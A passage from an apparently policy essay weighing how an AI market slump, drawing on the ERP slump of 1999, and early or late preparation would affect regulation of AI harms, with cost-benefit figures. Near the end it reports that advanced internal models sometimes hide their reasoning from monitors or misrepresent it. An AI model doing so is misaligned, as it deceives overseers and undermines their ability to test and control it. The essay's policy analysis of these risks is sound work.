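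The regulator would have to collect that evidence deliberately, because companies that abandon a project often move its staff elsewhere and few publish an account of what went wrong. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. From 2026 records of claims agents, a regulator might learn a good deal about how insurers supervise software, but little about the mistakes of a model released in 2029. Evidence from insurers also would not help much with hacking or loss of control.

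A retrenchment could also persuade politicians that the danger has passed, even if the models kept getting better, because sales figures and share prices are more visible than the results of internal tests. Legislators have limited time and can easily put off a bill about a technology that seems to be in decline. The EU's postponement suggests that deadlines slip even in a boom, but late standards were a practical obstacle, so the delay is not evidence of complacency.

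A slump would also put pressure on safety budgets. PeopleSoft cut 6 per cent of its staff during the ERP slump of 1999, and an AI company in similar trouble would first look to cut jobs that bring in no revenue. Some employees at frontier AI companies told Mills that they already fear their executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI could afford to leave its most capable models untrained for 11 days in September, but a company about to run out of cash might not accept such a delay. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, but a slump would make that promise harder to keep.

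ERP is also a warning about market concentration. In 1999 the five largest suppliers were SAP, Oracle, PeopleSoft, J.D. Edwards and Baan. After the slump Baan changed hands twice, PeopleSoft bought J.D. Edwards in 2003, and Oracle bought PeopleSoft in 2005, leaving only SAP and Oracle independent. Weak sales made the smaller companies easier to buy, though mature software markets often consolidate anyway.

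If AI went the same way, regulators would have fewer companies to inspect and could get to know each one well. But customers would have fewer alternatives during an outage, and a government would hesitate to suspend a model that half the economy relied on. A retrenchment could therefore bring the harm of concentration sooner, even while it delays job loss and faulty decisions.

A retrenchment would probably help with harms that grow with adoption, because lawmakers would be worse off only if it delayed their rules by more than it delayed the harms. For harms that need only one capable model, a retrenchment is more likely to hurt than help. Premise 5 is therefore true of some harms but false of others, including those that would be hardest to reverse.

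### Preparing for early and late dates

Nobody knows when these harms will become serious, so one view is that institutions should prepare for both early and late dates. They would adopt basic safeguards now, stay able to strengthen them quickly, and avoid decisions that make sense only if AI spreads on a particular schedule. OpenAI proposes something similar in its policy paper, with agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as models improve. OpenAI has an interest in which safeguards governments agree on, and a large company can afford early rules more easily than a small competitor can.

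Lawmakers might prepare by hiring people who can test models, requiring laboratories to report incidents, and collecting figures on how companies use AI. These steps are useful whether adoption reaches half of firms in 2028 or 2033. For example, the AI Office has the power to evaluate models, so it can examine a dangerous one as soon as it appears, without waiting for a new law.

The cost depends heavily on what the preparation involves. Suppose a testing agency costs $200 million and would allow a government to control a harm two years sooner if the harm comes early. If the harm does $2 billion of damage a year, the agency saves $4 billion in that case and nothing if the harm comes late. It is worth having if the chance of an early date is above 5 per cent:

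0.2 ÷ 4 = 5%

Suppose the government also imposes detailed duties at once, and complying with them costs businesses $1 billion. If the duties add no protection, the package is worthwhile only if the chance of an early date exceeds 30 per cent (1.2 ÷ 4). Duties that add protection could justify their cost, but lawmakers who act early know less about which ones will. The EU found that its high-risk rules burdened companies more than it had expected, and in 2026 it also softened a requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI.

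Preparing early also has drawbacks besides its expense. If officials warn of a harm in 2028 and it does not arrive until 2033, people may have stopped listening by 2032. An agency with little to do for five years will struggle to keep good engineers, who can earn far more at the companies it supervises. Rules written for one generation of models can fail to cover the next, as the AI Act's first draft did.

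Lawmakers could reduce some of these drawbacks by writing rules that take effect automatically when a threshold is reached. For hacking or loss of control, the threshold would have to be a level of capability, as in OpenAI's framework. Such a rule depends on accurate tests, but Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresent it.

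For job loss or faulty decisions, the threshold could be a level of adoption. Companies would then have no fixed date to plan for, a problem lawmakers wanted to avoid when they rejected the Commission's plan to wait for standards. Lawmakers would also have to specify whose count to use. A duty that began when half of firms used AI would already apply under Ramp's or McKinsey's figures, but under the Census Bureau's it would be more than two years away even if nothing interrupted adoption.
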